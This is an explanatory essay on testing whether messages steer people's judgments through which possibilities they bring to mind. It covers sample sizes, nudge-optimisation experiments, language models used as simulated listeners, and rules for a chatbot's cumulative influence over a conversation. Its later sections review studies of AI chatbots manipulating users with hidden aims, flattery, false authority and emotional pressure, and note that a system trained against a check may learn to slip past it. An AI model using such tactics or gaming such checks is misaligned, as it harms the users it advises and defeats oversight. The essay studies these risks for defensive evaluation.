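| The start counts as a sample | 0.317, 0.466 | Forbids | Permits | Permits |
| She adds one imaginary sample on each side | 0.442, 0.466 | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids |
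| Five steps per chain instead of three | 0.434, 0.453 | Permits | Permits | Permits |

In the second row, every verdict reverses because a listener whose chains start in proportion to the posterior is already right on average, so a reminder can only move her average answer away from the correct one. The imaginary samples in the fourth row come from *The Bayesian Sampler* (Zhu, Sanborn and Chater, 2020). The driver's real samples are the same as before, but her unprompted answer is now so close to 0.45 that the reminder moves it past that value.

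Counting the start changes the verdicts on the talk of rats but not those on the reminder. When both chains start at A2, the talk of rats now raises her judgment from 0.317 to 0.557 instead of lowering it. Her judgment is then 0.107 from the reference, compared with 0.133 under silence, so the silence rule permits a message it forbade when the start wasn't counted.

A mistake about the number of steps affects the matching rule most. The reminder passes that rule once each chain has five steps, the repeated talk of batteries passes at ten, and the honest report of the warning light passes only at twelve. With ten or eleven steps, the rule therefore permits the misleading talk of batteries but forbids the honest report. The silence rule's verdicts on these messages are the same for any number of steps, because the errors with and without the message shrink at about the same rate. Its verdicts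 depend on where the unprompted chains start.

A checker could try to infer the start and the number of steps from people's answers. *The samplr package* advises researchers to test first, on simulated data, whether a fitting procedure recovers the settings that produced the data. In this example it might not. Three steps from B1 give an unprompted judgment of 0.423, and five steps from A2 give 0.425, so a checker could hardly distinguish the two listeners by their unprompted answers alone. Moving both chains to the battery gives 0.486 for the first listener, which is further from the reference than silence, so the silence rule forbids it. It gives 0.472 for the second, which is slightly closer than silence, so the rule permits it. The listeners' answers differ more after they hear about the battery, but individual answers are so scattered that a checker would need close to two thousand listeners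 to detect the difference reliably.

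## Testing the model and the rule on people

The driver's starting fault and her three steps per chain were assumptions, and changing them reversed several verdicts. Before a checker uses a sampling model to decide what a speaker may say, she needs to know how well the model predicts real people's judgments and how accurate those predictions have to be.

The silence rule's verdict changes at the midpoint between the judgments without and with the message, so the closer the correct probability is to that midpoint, the more accuracy she needs. The gap was five points for the doctor's patient and is even larger for the insurance agent's question. But for the passer-by's single remark about the battery, the midpoint was 43.9% and the correct probability 45%. An error of little more than one point could reverse that verdict, even if the model is accurate enough for the other two cases.

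### Four groups and one question

The test question needs an answer that the checker can compute but participants can't read off a list, because naming possibilities has little effect when people can see them all. For example, participants could study an imaginary garage's repair records for a hundred cars that wouldn't start, one car at a time. Each record gives the fault and whether a warning light was on. The computer then picks one of the hundred cars at random, and participants estimate the probability that its fault was electrical. The checker can calculate the correct answer from the records and knows which facts each person has seen.

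Before they answer, the computer assigns participants at random to four groups:

1. The silence group waits for as long as the others take to read a message.
2. The neutral group reads a request to consider the question carefully, which names no fault.
3. The steering group reads the name of one fault. Participants watch the computer draw it at random from a list of faults, so that, as in the random-frame test, the choice tells them nothing.
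4. The evidence group learns that the car's warning light was on, and its message names no fault.

Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so the silence group's average answer estimates the other groups' silence baseline. In each group, some participants answer at once, some must think for two minutes first, and some answer the next day.

| Comparison | What it identifies |
|---|---|
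| Silence group and the correct answer | The unprompted error, which sets how much exaggeration the silence rule allows |
| Neutral and silence | The effect of receiving any message at all |
| Steering and neutral | The effect of naming the fault |
| Evidence and neutral | How fully people use evidence, once the checker knows the change Bayes' rule requires |
| Steering effect after two minutes and at once | Whether thought dilutes the effect, as in a chain, or leaves it in place, as blocked memories might |
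| Steering effect the next day and at once | Whether the effect lasts until a later decision |

The last two rows compare effects rather than raw answers, because judgments may drift with time even when nobody says anything.

The checker should fit the model to some messages and then predict the results for others, since a model with several adjustable settings can match the averages it was fitted to. Human forecasters provide a benchmark. DellaVigna and Linos compared academics' and practitioners' predictions with the results of "nudge unit" interventions, which change how choices are presented. Most forecasters overestimated the effects, but nudge practitioners were almost perfectly calibrated. If a sampling model predicts less accurately than an experienced practitioner, the checker has little reason to prefer it just because it uses equations.

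### How many people it takes

Suppose the checker wants to detect a shift of five percentage points between two groups. The standard formula for the number of people in each group is:

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² σ² / δ²

Here δ is the shift and σ is the standard deviation of individual answers. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the shift if it is real. With the driver's standard deviation of 22 points, each group needs n = 304 people, or 1,216 across the four groups. Real participants also remember different records and use the scale differently. If that raises the standard deviation to 30 points, each group needs about 565.

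Asking for an estimate before the message as well as after it can reduce these numbers. If the two estimates correlate at 0.6, adjusting for the first cuts the requirement from 304 to 195. But the first estimate also makes people think about the question, and they may start the second from where the first ended. An experimenter would therefore do better to ask only half of each group for a first estimate and check whether the message affects both halves equally.

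Testing whether extra thought weakens steering requires a much larger sample. If two minutes of thought halves a five-point effect, the experiment has to detect a 2.5-point difference between the effect with the extra thought and the effect without it. That takes about 2,430 people in each of four groups.

A small experiment can also make a harmful message look safe. With 50 people per group, the 95% margin of error on the shift is nearly nine points either way, so a result of "no significant effect" doesn't show that the shift is within a five-point limit. The checker should approve a message only if the whole 95% confidence interval lies within the limit.

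Testing many messages in one experiment takes fewer people than testing each one separately. Duckworth and Milkman (2022), in *A guide to megastudies*, recommend very large experiments that compare many treatments at once. Testing 16 messages in separate experiments would take 9,728 people. If all 16 share one silence group of 760, then 190 people per message are enough, which brings the total to 3,800. Studies of this size are practical. The UK government's *research into potentially harmful online choice architecture*, for example, included an online experiment on default options with 5,889 participants.

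But a large sample doesn't guarantee that a result will hold elsewhere. Szaszi, Goldstein and colleagues point out that messages about what other people do can work in one population or setting and fail in another, and that there is little published evidence on how far nudges generalise. The garage experiment tests memories that are only minutes old, so the checker would need to repeat at least part of it with people's own memories and a decision that matters to them.

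### Different listeners with the same averages

Even a very large experiment may not reveal how its participants think. A simple model shows why. A listener samples a few possible faults and answers with the share that are electrical. Her first sample is her starting hypothesis, but if a message names a fault, that fault replaces it. She draws the later samples independently from her own posterior, which depends on her prior.

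Suppose the silence group averages 50% and people who hear about the battery average 60%. The three listeners below all fit those results exactly.

| Samples | Chance that the unprompted start is electrical | Chance that each later sample is electrical | Silence | Battery named | Fuel pump named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 20% | 50% | 60% | 10% |
| 5 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 60% | 40% |
| 10 | 0% | 56% | 50% | 60% | 50% |

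The three listeners differ in what they would believe after unlimited thought, shown in the third column. If the checker uses the listener's own premises as the standard, the silence rule forbids the remark about the battery for the first two listeners and permits it for the third.

Naming a fault outside the focal set separates them, as the last column shows. In this model, the gap between the answers after "battery" and "fuel pump" is one divided by the number of samples. But this only works if every listener starts from the named fault. Suppose another listener draws five samples, ignores half the messages, and never starts at an electrical fault unprompted. If each later sample has a 62.5% chance of being electrical, her averages are 50%, 60% and 50%, the same as in the last row.

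Repeated answers can distinguish these two, because answers vary more when they rest on fewer samples. In the silence condition, her answers have a standard deviation of 19 points with five samples, compared with 15 for the listener with ten. The experimenter has to ask the question several times, preferably on different days and among other questions, because someone who remembers her last answer may repeat it.

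If people list their thoughts as they come to mind, the experimenter can see which fault was the starting point and whether the message changed it. Lists are a poor guide to the number of samples, though. Hardisty and colleagues' participants listed 2.7 thoughts on average, while the fits to Dasgupta and colleagues' scenes needed more than a hundred samples. Writing a list can also change the judgment, so only some participants should do it.

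If each sample takes about the same time, response times roughly indicate how many samples a person drew. They are harder to interpret if people stop as soon as one answer is far enough ahead, because a quick answer may then come from someone whose first few samples happened to agree rather than from someone in a hurry. Randomly assigning how long people have to think avoids part of this problem.

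Ellis (2023), in *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language*, found the same trade-off with a fuller model. In one task, people see a few numbers, such as 16, 8, 2 and 64, and rate how likely other numbers are to follow the same rule. In Ellis's model, a language model proposes rules in plain English, and a program weights each rule by its prior and by how well it explains the numbers. With 50 to 100 proposals, the model fitted people's ratings decently with an off-the-shelf prior and very closely with a prior tuned to human ratings. A poor fit can therefore come from too few samples or from the wrong prior. The ratings were averages over eight people, and Ellis suggests that each person might need only a couple of dozen samples. A checker who fits a model to group averages can easily overestimate how many rules each person considers.

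### Listeners who are not average

The silence rule compares average judgments, so it can miss harm to some listeners. Suppose a risk is really 15%. Half of the listeners had never thought of it, and a message raises their estimates from 0% to 12%. The other half had correctly estimated 15%, and the message raises their estimates to 24%. The average rises from 7.5% to 18%, which is closer to the truth, so the message easily passes the rule, even though half of the listeners went from exactly right to nine points too high.

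*When Do Nudges Increase Welfare?*, by Allcott, Cohen and colleagues, shows that a nudge's effect on welfare depends on how it changes the variance of people's errors as well as the average. In their experiments, labels reduced purchases of sugary drinks and of cars with low fuel economy, but may still have left people worse off.

The people a message affects most may also be the least protected. Temple University's *A nudge in the right direction* reports Crystal Reeck's finding that nudges work best on consumers with lower socioeconomic status and less background knowledge. A rule could require a message to pass separately for listeners who know the subject and those who don't. Each subgroup would then need 304 people per condition, and someone would have to choose the subgroups before seeing the results.

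No checker can test every kind of listener. In *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality*, Manski and Sheshinski (2023) studied policies for people whose beliefs about risks are wrong, using medical decisions as an example. They concluded that finding the best policy takes extensive knowledge that planners rarely have, and that researchers should treat the planner as boundedly rational too. This is a good reason to use the model to catch large harms rather than to fine-tune what people believe.

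### Using a model to design influence

The best evidence that a model of limited thinking can predict influence comes from experiments that used such a model to influence people. Callaway, Hardy and Griffiths (2020), in *Optimal nudging*, apply the resource-rational argument by treating thinking as a series of decisions about whether to continue. At each moment, a person can make the effort to get one more piece of information or stop and choose the option that looks best. A nudge reduces the effort needed to get some pieces of information. The designer describes the decision in this form, lists the changes she could make, writes her goal as a formula, and has a computer search for the change that scores highest.

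Callaway and colleagues made thinking visible with a game in which people click to see information. Players chose among six gambles, each with three possible payouts, some of them hidden. Revealing a hidden payout took up to four clicks, and players lost a point for each click. In half the rounds, the program used its model to decide which payouts to make easier to reveal, removing six clicks in total. In the other half, it removed two clicks from each of three payouts chosen at random.

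| Average per round, 150 recruits | Random changes | Changes the model chose |
|---|---|---|
| Payout from the chosen gamble | 85.54 | 93.14 |
| Cost of clicks | 3.99 | 3.48 |
| Net earnings | 81.55 | 89.66 |

The model's changes led people to better choices with less effort, and this didn't require predicting their thinking exactly. The program assumed that players pick each click as if they had to make their final choice right after it, which only approximates the best strategy.

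In 2023 Callaway and colleagues extended the work to several common nudges. Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025), in *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, describe the new game. A table shows how many points each type of prize is worth, but hides how many of each prize, from 0 to 10, are in each basket. The player can pay to uncover cells and then chooses a basket. Cherep and colleagues' later paper, *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* (2026), gives the human results:

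- When the program offered one basket as a default, 88% of people's choices were for it, against 51% for the equivalent basket when there was no default. Because the default was the basket with the most prizes, average earnings rose from 161 to 175 points.
- When the program suggested a basket at random and revealed one of its best cells, people took it 35% of the time if the suggestion came at the start, and 25% if it came after they had made a provisional choice. Earnings hardly changed.
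- When the program made one type of prize cheaper to inspect, people looked there first 94% of the time if it was the most valuable type, and 57% of the time if it wasn't.

The final experiment compared three ways of choosing which cells to reveal for free. Every game began with six cells visible, three of them chosen at random. People earned 163 points on average when the other three were also random, 170 when they were the most extreme values (a sensible rule of thumb), and 175 when the resource-rational model chose them.

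A dishonest designer could use the same method. Suppose two prizes count equally. Basket 1 holds 8 of the first and 2 of the second, and basket 2 holds 5 and 7, so basket 2 is better by 12 to 10. A program shows the player one of these true numbers. She expects 5 in every hidden cell and thinks clicking to reveal more is not worthwhile. If the program reveals the 7 in basket 2, she expects 12 there and 10 in basket 1, so she chooses the better basket. If it reveals the 8 in basket 1, she expects 13 there and 10 in basket 2, so she chooses the worse one.

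Callaway and colleagues give a formula for each goal in their 2020 paper. One maximises the value of the person's choice, and the other maximises the chance that she takes a particular option, whatever it is worth to her. They say switching between them would be trivial. They also argue that writing the goal down makes nudges more transparent and could let people control how a system nudges them. A checker could demand the formula from anyone who optimises messages, although a seller can reach the second goal by trial and error without writing it down.

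These experiments support the prediction of influence better than they support a model of memory. Uncovering a cell gives the player a new fact, so the program was selecting evidence, not steering which memories came to mind. Callaway and colleagues acknowledge that outside such games, a designer has to infer people's thinking from their behaviour. Their method also does not account for what a player might infer from the nudge, such as why the program made one payout cheap to uncover.

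### Language models as stand-in listeners

Each test requires paying thousands of participants, and a developer may want to check millions of messages. The developer may therefore be tempted to ask a language model how a person would react, or to have it play the listener.

Cherep and colleagues tested the second idea by giving the basket game to eight language models in a 2025 paper and fourteen in a 2026 paper. Most responded to nudges far more strongly than people did. GPT-4o and three other models accepted the default every time. When the cheap prize wasn't the most valuable, GPT-4o looked there first 83% of the time and Gemini 1.5 Pro 100%, compared with 57% for people. But o3 Mini erred in the other direction with late suggestions, taking them 7% of the time, compared with 25% for people. Showing the models a dozen games that people had played made some of them search more like people,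 but didn't remove their sensitivity to nudges.

These differences did not show in the models' earnings. With a default present, nearly all the models earned 175 to 179 points, close to the human average of 175, although many accepted the default without checking whether it was good. A developer who compared only earnings would have judged these models good stand-ins for people.

The strongest reasoning models in the study, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, mostly didn't differ significantly from people. This is encouraging but doesn't prove that they match people closely enough for a rule. The match also depends on how much reasoning the model is set to do. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 took early suggestions 64% of the time, nearly twice the human rate, and accepted 99% of defaults. With medium reasoning, it accepted fewer defaults than people did, at more than a hundred times the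 cost.

There may be no single setting that suits every message. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) had 3,600 AI agents, built on six newer models, shop in a simulated grocery store. More reasoning made the agents less susceptible to defaults but more susceptible to social influence. A developer who tuned the reasoning until the agents matched people on defaults could therefore make them match people less closely on social influence.

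Asking a model to predict a person's reaction may produce the opposite error. Cherep and colleagues cite a finding by Liu and colleagues that language models overestimate how rational people are. Such a model would predict that a customer will dismiss the insurance agent's question about stomach cancer, so it would approve the question. The same model might be too easily swayed when it plays the customer.

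Further training on human data might help. Cherep and colleagues cite Binz and Schulz (2023) as evidence that a language model may predict people's behaviour accurately after such training. But a good match on old experiments wouldn't show that the model can predict the effect of a new message. The effect of reminders is particularly difficult to predict, because the model has no memory of walking past the bus depot that it could fail to recall when an agent praises the park.

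Ellis's results suggest a more limited use for language models. GPT-4's own ratings in the number game were very different from people's, but a program that had an explicit prior and used a language model only to propose rules predicted human ratings closely. Similarly, a checker could have a language model list the illnesses that a question might bring to mind, then weight them using a sampling model fitted to people. She could also use the language model to find suspicious messages among millions and test those in the four-group experiment. The messages it doesn't flag would go untested on people, so she should add a random sample of them to the experiment.

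## Applying the rule to an AI system's conversations

The silence rule and the even-handedness rule apply to one message at a time. An AI system may send twenty messages to the same person and hold similar conversations with millions of others, so a slight bias in its choice of examples can affect many decisions. But a checker can give an AI system the same facts as often as she likes and see what else it would have said, which she can't do with an estate agent.

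### From a log to a total

Suppose a homeowner asks a chatbot whether to buy flood insurance, and an insurer pays for the chatbot. To judge the whole conversation, the checker can take four steps:

1. Log the facts the chatbot looked up, the instructions it had, the examples it named and their order, along with the examples it could have named instead.
2. Write alternative replies that keep the facts and change the examples or their order.
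3. Predict the homeowner's judgment after each version with a sampling model, or measure it on people.
4. Add up the effects over the conversation.

Nobody can list everything a language model might have said, but the checker can run the same prompt several hundred times and record which possibilities come up. She should also log what the user saw but didn't use. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied people writing short essays about social media with an AI assistant that suggested how to continue. The software recorded each suggestion and whether the writer accepted, edited or ignored it. Some writers who rejected a suggestion still wrote about its topic, if only to argue against it.

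The second step requires care about what counts as an example. Suppose the chatbot gives the local flood risk and then describes a family coming downstairs to find the carpet under water. An alternative reply could leave out the family, describe them before giving the risk, or describe a family who have paid for insurance for thirty years without claiming. If the chatbot instead says the house next door flooded in 2019, every version has to include that fact, because the homeowner may not have known it.

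The third step is harder for a conversation than for a single message, because a different reply would have led the homeowner to ask a different next question. Ten replies with two versions each allow 1,024 combinations, before counting anything the homeowner says. One solution is to have the system choose at random between the versions at each turn. The checker can then compare the final judgments of everyone who received one version of, for example, the third reply with those of everyone who received the other, because the remaining choices average out. She should do this with real customers only if she expects every version to pass the rule. She can test suspicious versions on paid volunteers and tell them afterwards what she did.

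### Small shifts that add up

A rule needs some tolerance for each reply, because neither a model nor an experiment can measure the effect of one sentence to a fraction of a percentage point. Suppose the tolerance is two points. The homeowner correctly puts his flood risk at 10%, and each reply raises his estimate by 1.5 points without adding evidence. Every reply passes, but if none of the effect fades, his estimate reaches 40% after twenty replies.

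How far he actually goes depends on how much of each shift survives to the next turn:

| Share of a shift that survives each turn | Total after 1 reply | 5 replies | 10 replies | 20 replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.5 points | 7.5 | 15.0 | 30.0 |
| 80% | 1.5 points | 5.0 | 6.7 | 7.4 |
| Half | 1.5 points | 2.9 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

There is little direct evidence about which row is realistic. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports an experiment in which people judged whether a set of twelve faces looked more sad or more happy, saw an AI's answer, and could then change their own. They changed it in about 33% of trials when the AI disagreed and almost never when it agreed. Over 300 trials, interacting with a biased AI made people's judgments more biased, so small influences can build up. But the participants may have been treating the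 AI's answers as evidence, so the experiment is a weak guide to how long the effect of a vivid example lasts.

The checker therefore needs a limit for the whole conversation as well as for each reply. Let J(t) be the listener's judgment after turn t, P(t) the reference posterior given all the evidence so far, and K(t) the judgment she would have reached if every reply had stated the same facts plainly. With a limit L, the tighter version of the silence rule becomes:

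|J(t) − P(t)| ≤ |K(t) − P(t)| + L, at every turn t

With L at five points, the chatbot breaks the rule on its fourth reply if none of the effect of earlier replies fades. If 80% of the effect survives from one reply to the next, the chatbot narrowly breaks the rule on its fifth reply, and if half survives, it never breaks it.

The checker has to measure K(t) from the start of the conversation. If it compared each reply with the homeowner's judgment just before it, that judgment would already include the effect of the earlier replies, and the chatbot could use up the full limit again with every reply. The rule also has to hold at every turn, because otherwise the chatbot could frighten him into estimating 30%, sell him the policy, and then reassure him until he was back at 10%. If the chatbot remembers its users, the limit should cover all its conversations with him about floods, or the chatbot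 could spread the same influence over a week.

Uneven selection of facts is also easier to see across many replies. Suppose the chatbot reports one fact in each of twenty replies, and fifteen of these facts favour buying. A chatbot that was equally likely to pick either side would reach fifteen or more about 2% of the time. The result is suspicious but far from conclusive, partly because the facts may really favour buying. The checker can settle the matter by running the same prompts with the stake reversed, so that the chatbot's owner profits when people don't buy. To detect a difference as small as 52% against 50%, she needs about 9,800 replies under each stake. A computer can produce these quickly, but collecting that many from an estate agent would be impractical.

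### What a proof would cover

If the model of the listener is simple enough, a checker can prove a limit on steering instead of estimating it. The driver whose car had four possible faults, for example, ran two chains of three steps each. A speaker who supplies no evidence can influence her only by changing where her chains start. The checker can calculate her judgment for every possible start, and it always lies between 40.9% and 48.6%. The reference is 45%, so no suggestion can leave her judgment more than 4.1 points away from it.

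The proof is sound, but it applies to the modelled driver. If a real driver also counts her starting hypothesis as a sample, repeated talk of batteries takes her to 61.5%, which is 16.5 points from the reference. Nothing in the mathematics would warn the checker of this. A guarantee therefore has to include a bound on how wrong the model may be about real people. If the model's error is at most η points per turn, then after n turns:

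actual total ≤ predicted total + nη

With an error of half a point per turn, twenty turns add ten points of uncertainty. The checker then can't guarantee a limit of five points even for a chatbot whose predicted effect is zero. The errors would partly cancel if they were independent and equally likely to go either way, but a system trained to influence people while passing her check will tend to find replies whose effect her model underestimates. So η has to cover the worst reply the system could find.

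Testing whole conversations on people avoids adding up an error for each turn. If the average shift is two points with a margin of error of two, the upper end is four, which is within the limit of five. When individual answers have a standard deviation of 30 points, getting that margin takes about 1,730 people who receive the chatbot's own replies and as many who receive the plain ones. The result is an estimate for people like those tested, discussing the subjects tested, and can't be applied with certainty to any one user.

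Some properties of the system can be checked without a listener model. If the program that selects facts never receives the name of the company paying for the chatbot, an engineer can prove from the code that the name doesn't affect the selection. But hiding the name doesn't make the system even-handed if training has already rewarded the language model for sales, because the preference is then built into the model.

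### What current evaluations measure

None of the recent evaluations of manipulation by AI systems follows these steps. The nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro by Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind come closest to real conversations. They covered public policy, investment and food supplements. Each participant gave a judgment from 0 to 100, then either exchanged at least five messages with the model or turned over six information cards. Participants then gave a second judgment and could give up part of a bonus to act on it.

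The cards were as one-sided as the model, so the comparison is between two forms of persuasion. The conversations and the cards also differed in their facts, their length and whether people could ask questions. When the model did better, as it did in the investment studies, it may have explained the funds better, brought different possibilities to mind, or both. Counting manipulative cues doesn't separate these explanations either. Beliefs tended to change less in conversations with appeals to fear or guilt, and more in those that maligned other people. These are correlations, and the model may have appealed to fear when a participant was already resisting.

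In *CogManip*, Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026) replaced the participants with a user simulated by GPT-4o. They ran 13 models through 1,000 scenarios, such as choosing a pension product or asking for emotional support, producing 13,000 four-turn dialogues. GPT-4o also scored each dialogue from 0 to 10 on each of 15 manipulative strategies. Four models averaged more than 30 points out of a possible 150. Vague and flattering answers were most common early on, false claims of fact and authority in the middle, and emotional pressure near the end. A checker who sampled single replies could easily miss this sequence.

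Simulated users also ended up less able to resist in dialogues with higher manipulation scores, with a correlation of about −0.89 between averages for each model and type of scenario. But an AI judge scored both manipulation and ability to resist, so part of the correlation may reflect how the judge reads a dialogue. The evaluation also has no standard for what the user should have believed, so a model that steered someone by naming one true and relevant possibility could score zero.

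In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) tested DISARM, an interface meant to protect people from manipulative chatbots. Their 488 participants asked a chatbot for advice without knowing that it had a harmful aim, such as pushing them towards risky investments. About half used DISARM, which interrupted after the third reply to warn that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on it labelled manipulative replies, and users could open an explanation of the tactic and the chatbot's possible motive, or a summary of the whole conversation. After seven to ten messages, beliefs had moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's aim without DISARM and 3.3 points with it.

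This is a large effect, but the interface used information that a real one would lack. The chatbot chose its tactic before writing each reply, and DISARM had access to that plan. When the researchers tried to identify tactics from the text alone, two people agreed only moderately with each other, and an AI classifier hardly agreed with them at all. DISARM also gave users evidence that the chatbot had a hidden motive, which is a reason they should discount its advice, so the 12-point difference doesn't show how much of the original shift was steering.

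So none of the three evaluations separates a change in samples from a change in evidence. That would take a comparison that keeps the facts fixed and changes only the examples, their order or the wording.

The wider evidence has the same gap. *Influence and manipulation* (2026), a section of the International AI Safety Report, finds that AI systems can change beliefs in laboratory studies, often at least as well as people who aren't experts in persuasion. In one study using trivia questions, AI systems shifted people's answers by 17 percentage points, compared with 9 for human persuaders. Longer and more personal interactions seem to increase the effect. But there is little systematic evidence that manipulation by AI is widespread or especially effective outside the laboratory, where people hear competing views and have more to lose by being wrong. According to the section, researchers also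 have a limited understanding of how such manipulation works and don't know whether AI systems can instil false beliefs as easily as true ones.

### When the system supplies the examples

Experiments on suggestions and summaries come closer to isolating what people sample. Bhat and colleagues analysed essays from 1,291 writing sessions in which some people had an assistant that favoured social media, some had one that criticised it, and some had none. Compared with people who had no assistant, those with the critical one wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness, and those with the favourable one wrote more about global connections. People were more likely to write about a topic if it appeared in the suggestions, even after the analysis accounted for the text they had accepted directly.

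Interviews with 19 other writers suggest why. Suggestions appeared after a pause of about two seconds, often before people had finished thinking of their own ideas. One writer said they wouldn't have thought of misinformation and hate speech unprompted, and another started thinking less about the advantages of social media. Both reports fit the idea that suggestions add some samples and crowd out others. Nearly everyone has heard of online bullying, so these suggestions probably reminded people of things they already knew more than they informed them. But the analysis concerns what people wrote, which can change without their beliefs changing.

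*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* also measured beliefs, in two experiments with 2,582 people. A survey after the writing task found that participants' attitudes had moved towards the assistant's position. According to Scientific American, this happened even among people who used none of the suggested text. The assistant also influenced people more than similar suggestions shown as static text, so information alone doesn't explain the whole effect. The extra influence might come from what the suggestions brought to mind during writing, or from people persuading themselves as they wrote.

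Position can matter too. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock search results. Participants' attitudes moved towards the AI summary's stance, and moved further when the summary was at the top of the page than when it was in the middle. Position had no such effect on their intentions or their support for policies. Moving a summary adds no facts, so this comparison nearly separates steering from informing, though some people may have skipped a summary in the middle of the page. *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), an experiment on product reviews with 278 people, found that participants often underestimated how much AI summaries had influenced them. A checker therefore can't rely on asking users whether a system steered them.

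### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is a balanced list of possibilities, but a list with an equal number from each side can still steer a person's judgment. Suppose a chatbot names one electrical fault and one fuel fault to the driver, and each starts one chain. If it names the battery and the fuel filter, her judgment is 45.5%. If it names chewed wiring and the fuel pump, her judgment is 42.2%. A list of the most probable faults with their probabilities would be safer, and when a question has only a few possible answers, the chatbot can name them all. For an illness with hundreds of possible causes, a long list takes time to read and may frighten people, but they can easily forget causes that a short list leaves out.

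Alternatively, the system can ask for the user's own ideas first. A writing assistant could wait until the writer has listed a few points, and a medical chatbot could ask what the patient suspects before it suggests anything. The user then starts from her own hypotheses, and the checker gets a record of what she thought before the system influenced her. But this takes longer, and it can make the advice less useful. Family doctors did better when they received a list of diagnoses before they began than when they received one after committing to an answer. Asking first would also let a sycophantic chatbot find out the user's opinion and agree with it.

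A third remedy is to state how the system chose its examples. General warnings do little. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss real conflicts in their lives with an AI system. A label saying that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong made them trust it less, but didn't reliably reduce the chatbot's influence on how right they felt or how willing they were to repair the relationship. Warnings about the biased writing assistant didn't reduce its influence either.

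DISARM's more specific disclosures worked much better, although the studies differ in too many ways to show that being specific was the reason. A one-line hint about missing numbers also helped participants in Enke's experiment. So a statement such as "these are the three most common causes, and I have left out about forty rarer ones" seems more promising than "I may be biased", but it would need testing.

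Disclosure can also reduce trust that a system deserves. Participants who used DISARM rated the chatbot as less reliable and less ethical. They were right, because every participant talked to a manipulative chatbot, but this also means the experiment can't show how often such labels would turn people away from good advice. Yue and colleagues changed the system's instructions instead. When they told DeepSeek-V3.2 to be objective and respect the user's autonomy, it used less emotional blackmail and encouraged less dependence, but it scored higher for vagueness and for subtly redefining the user's problem.

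No remedy can remove selection completely because, as Bhat and colleagues point out, even an assistant that avoids taking sides has to choose which examples and arguments to present. If, to avoid steering anyone, a chatbot named no illnesses, the traveller with a fever would still blame something she ate.
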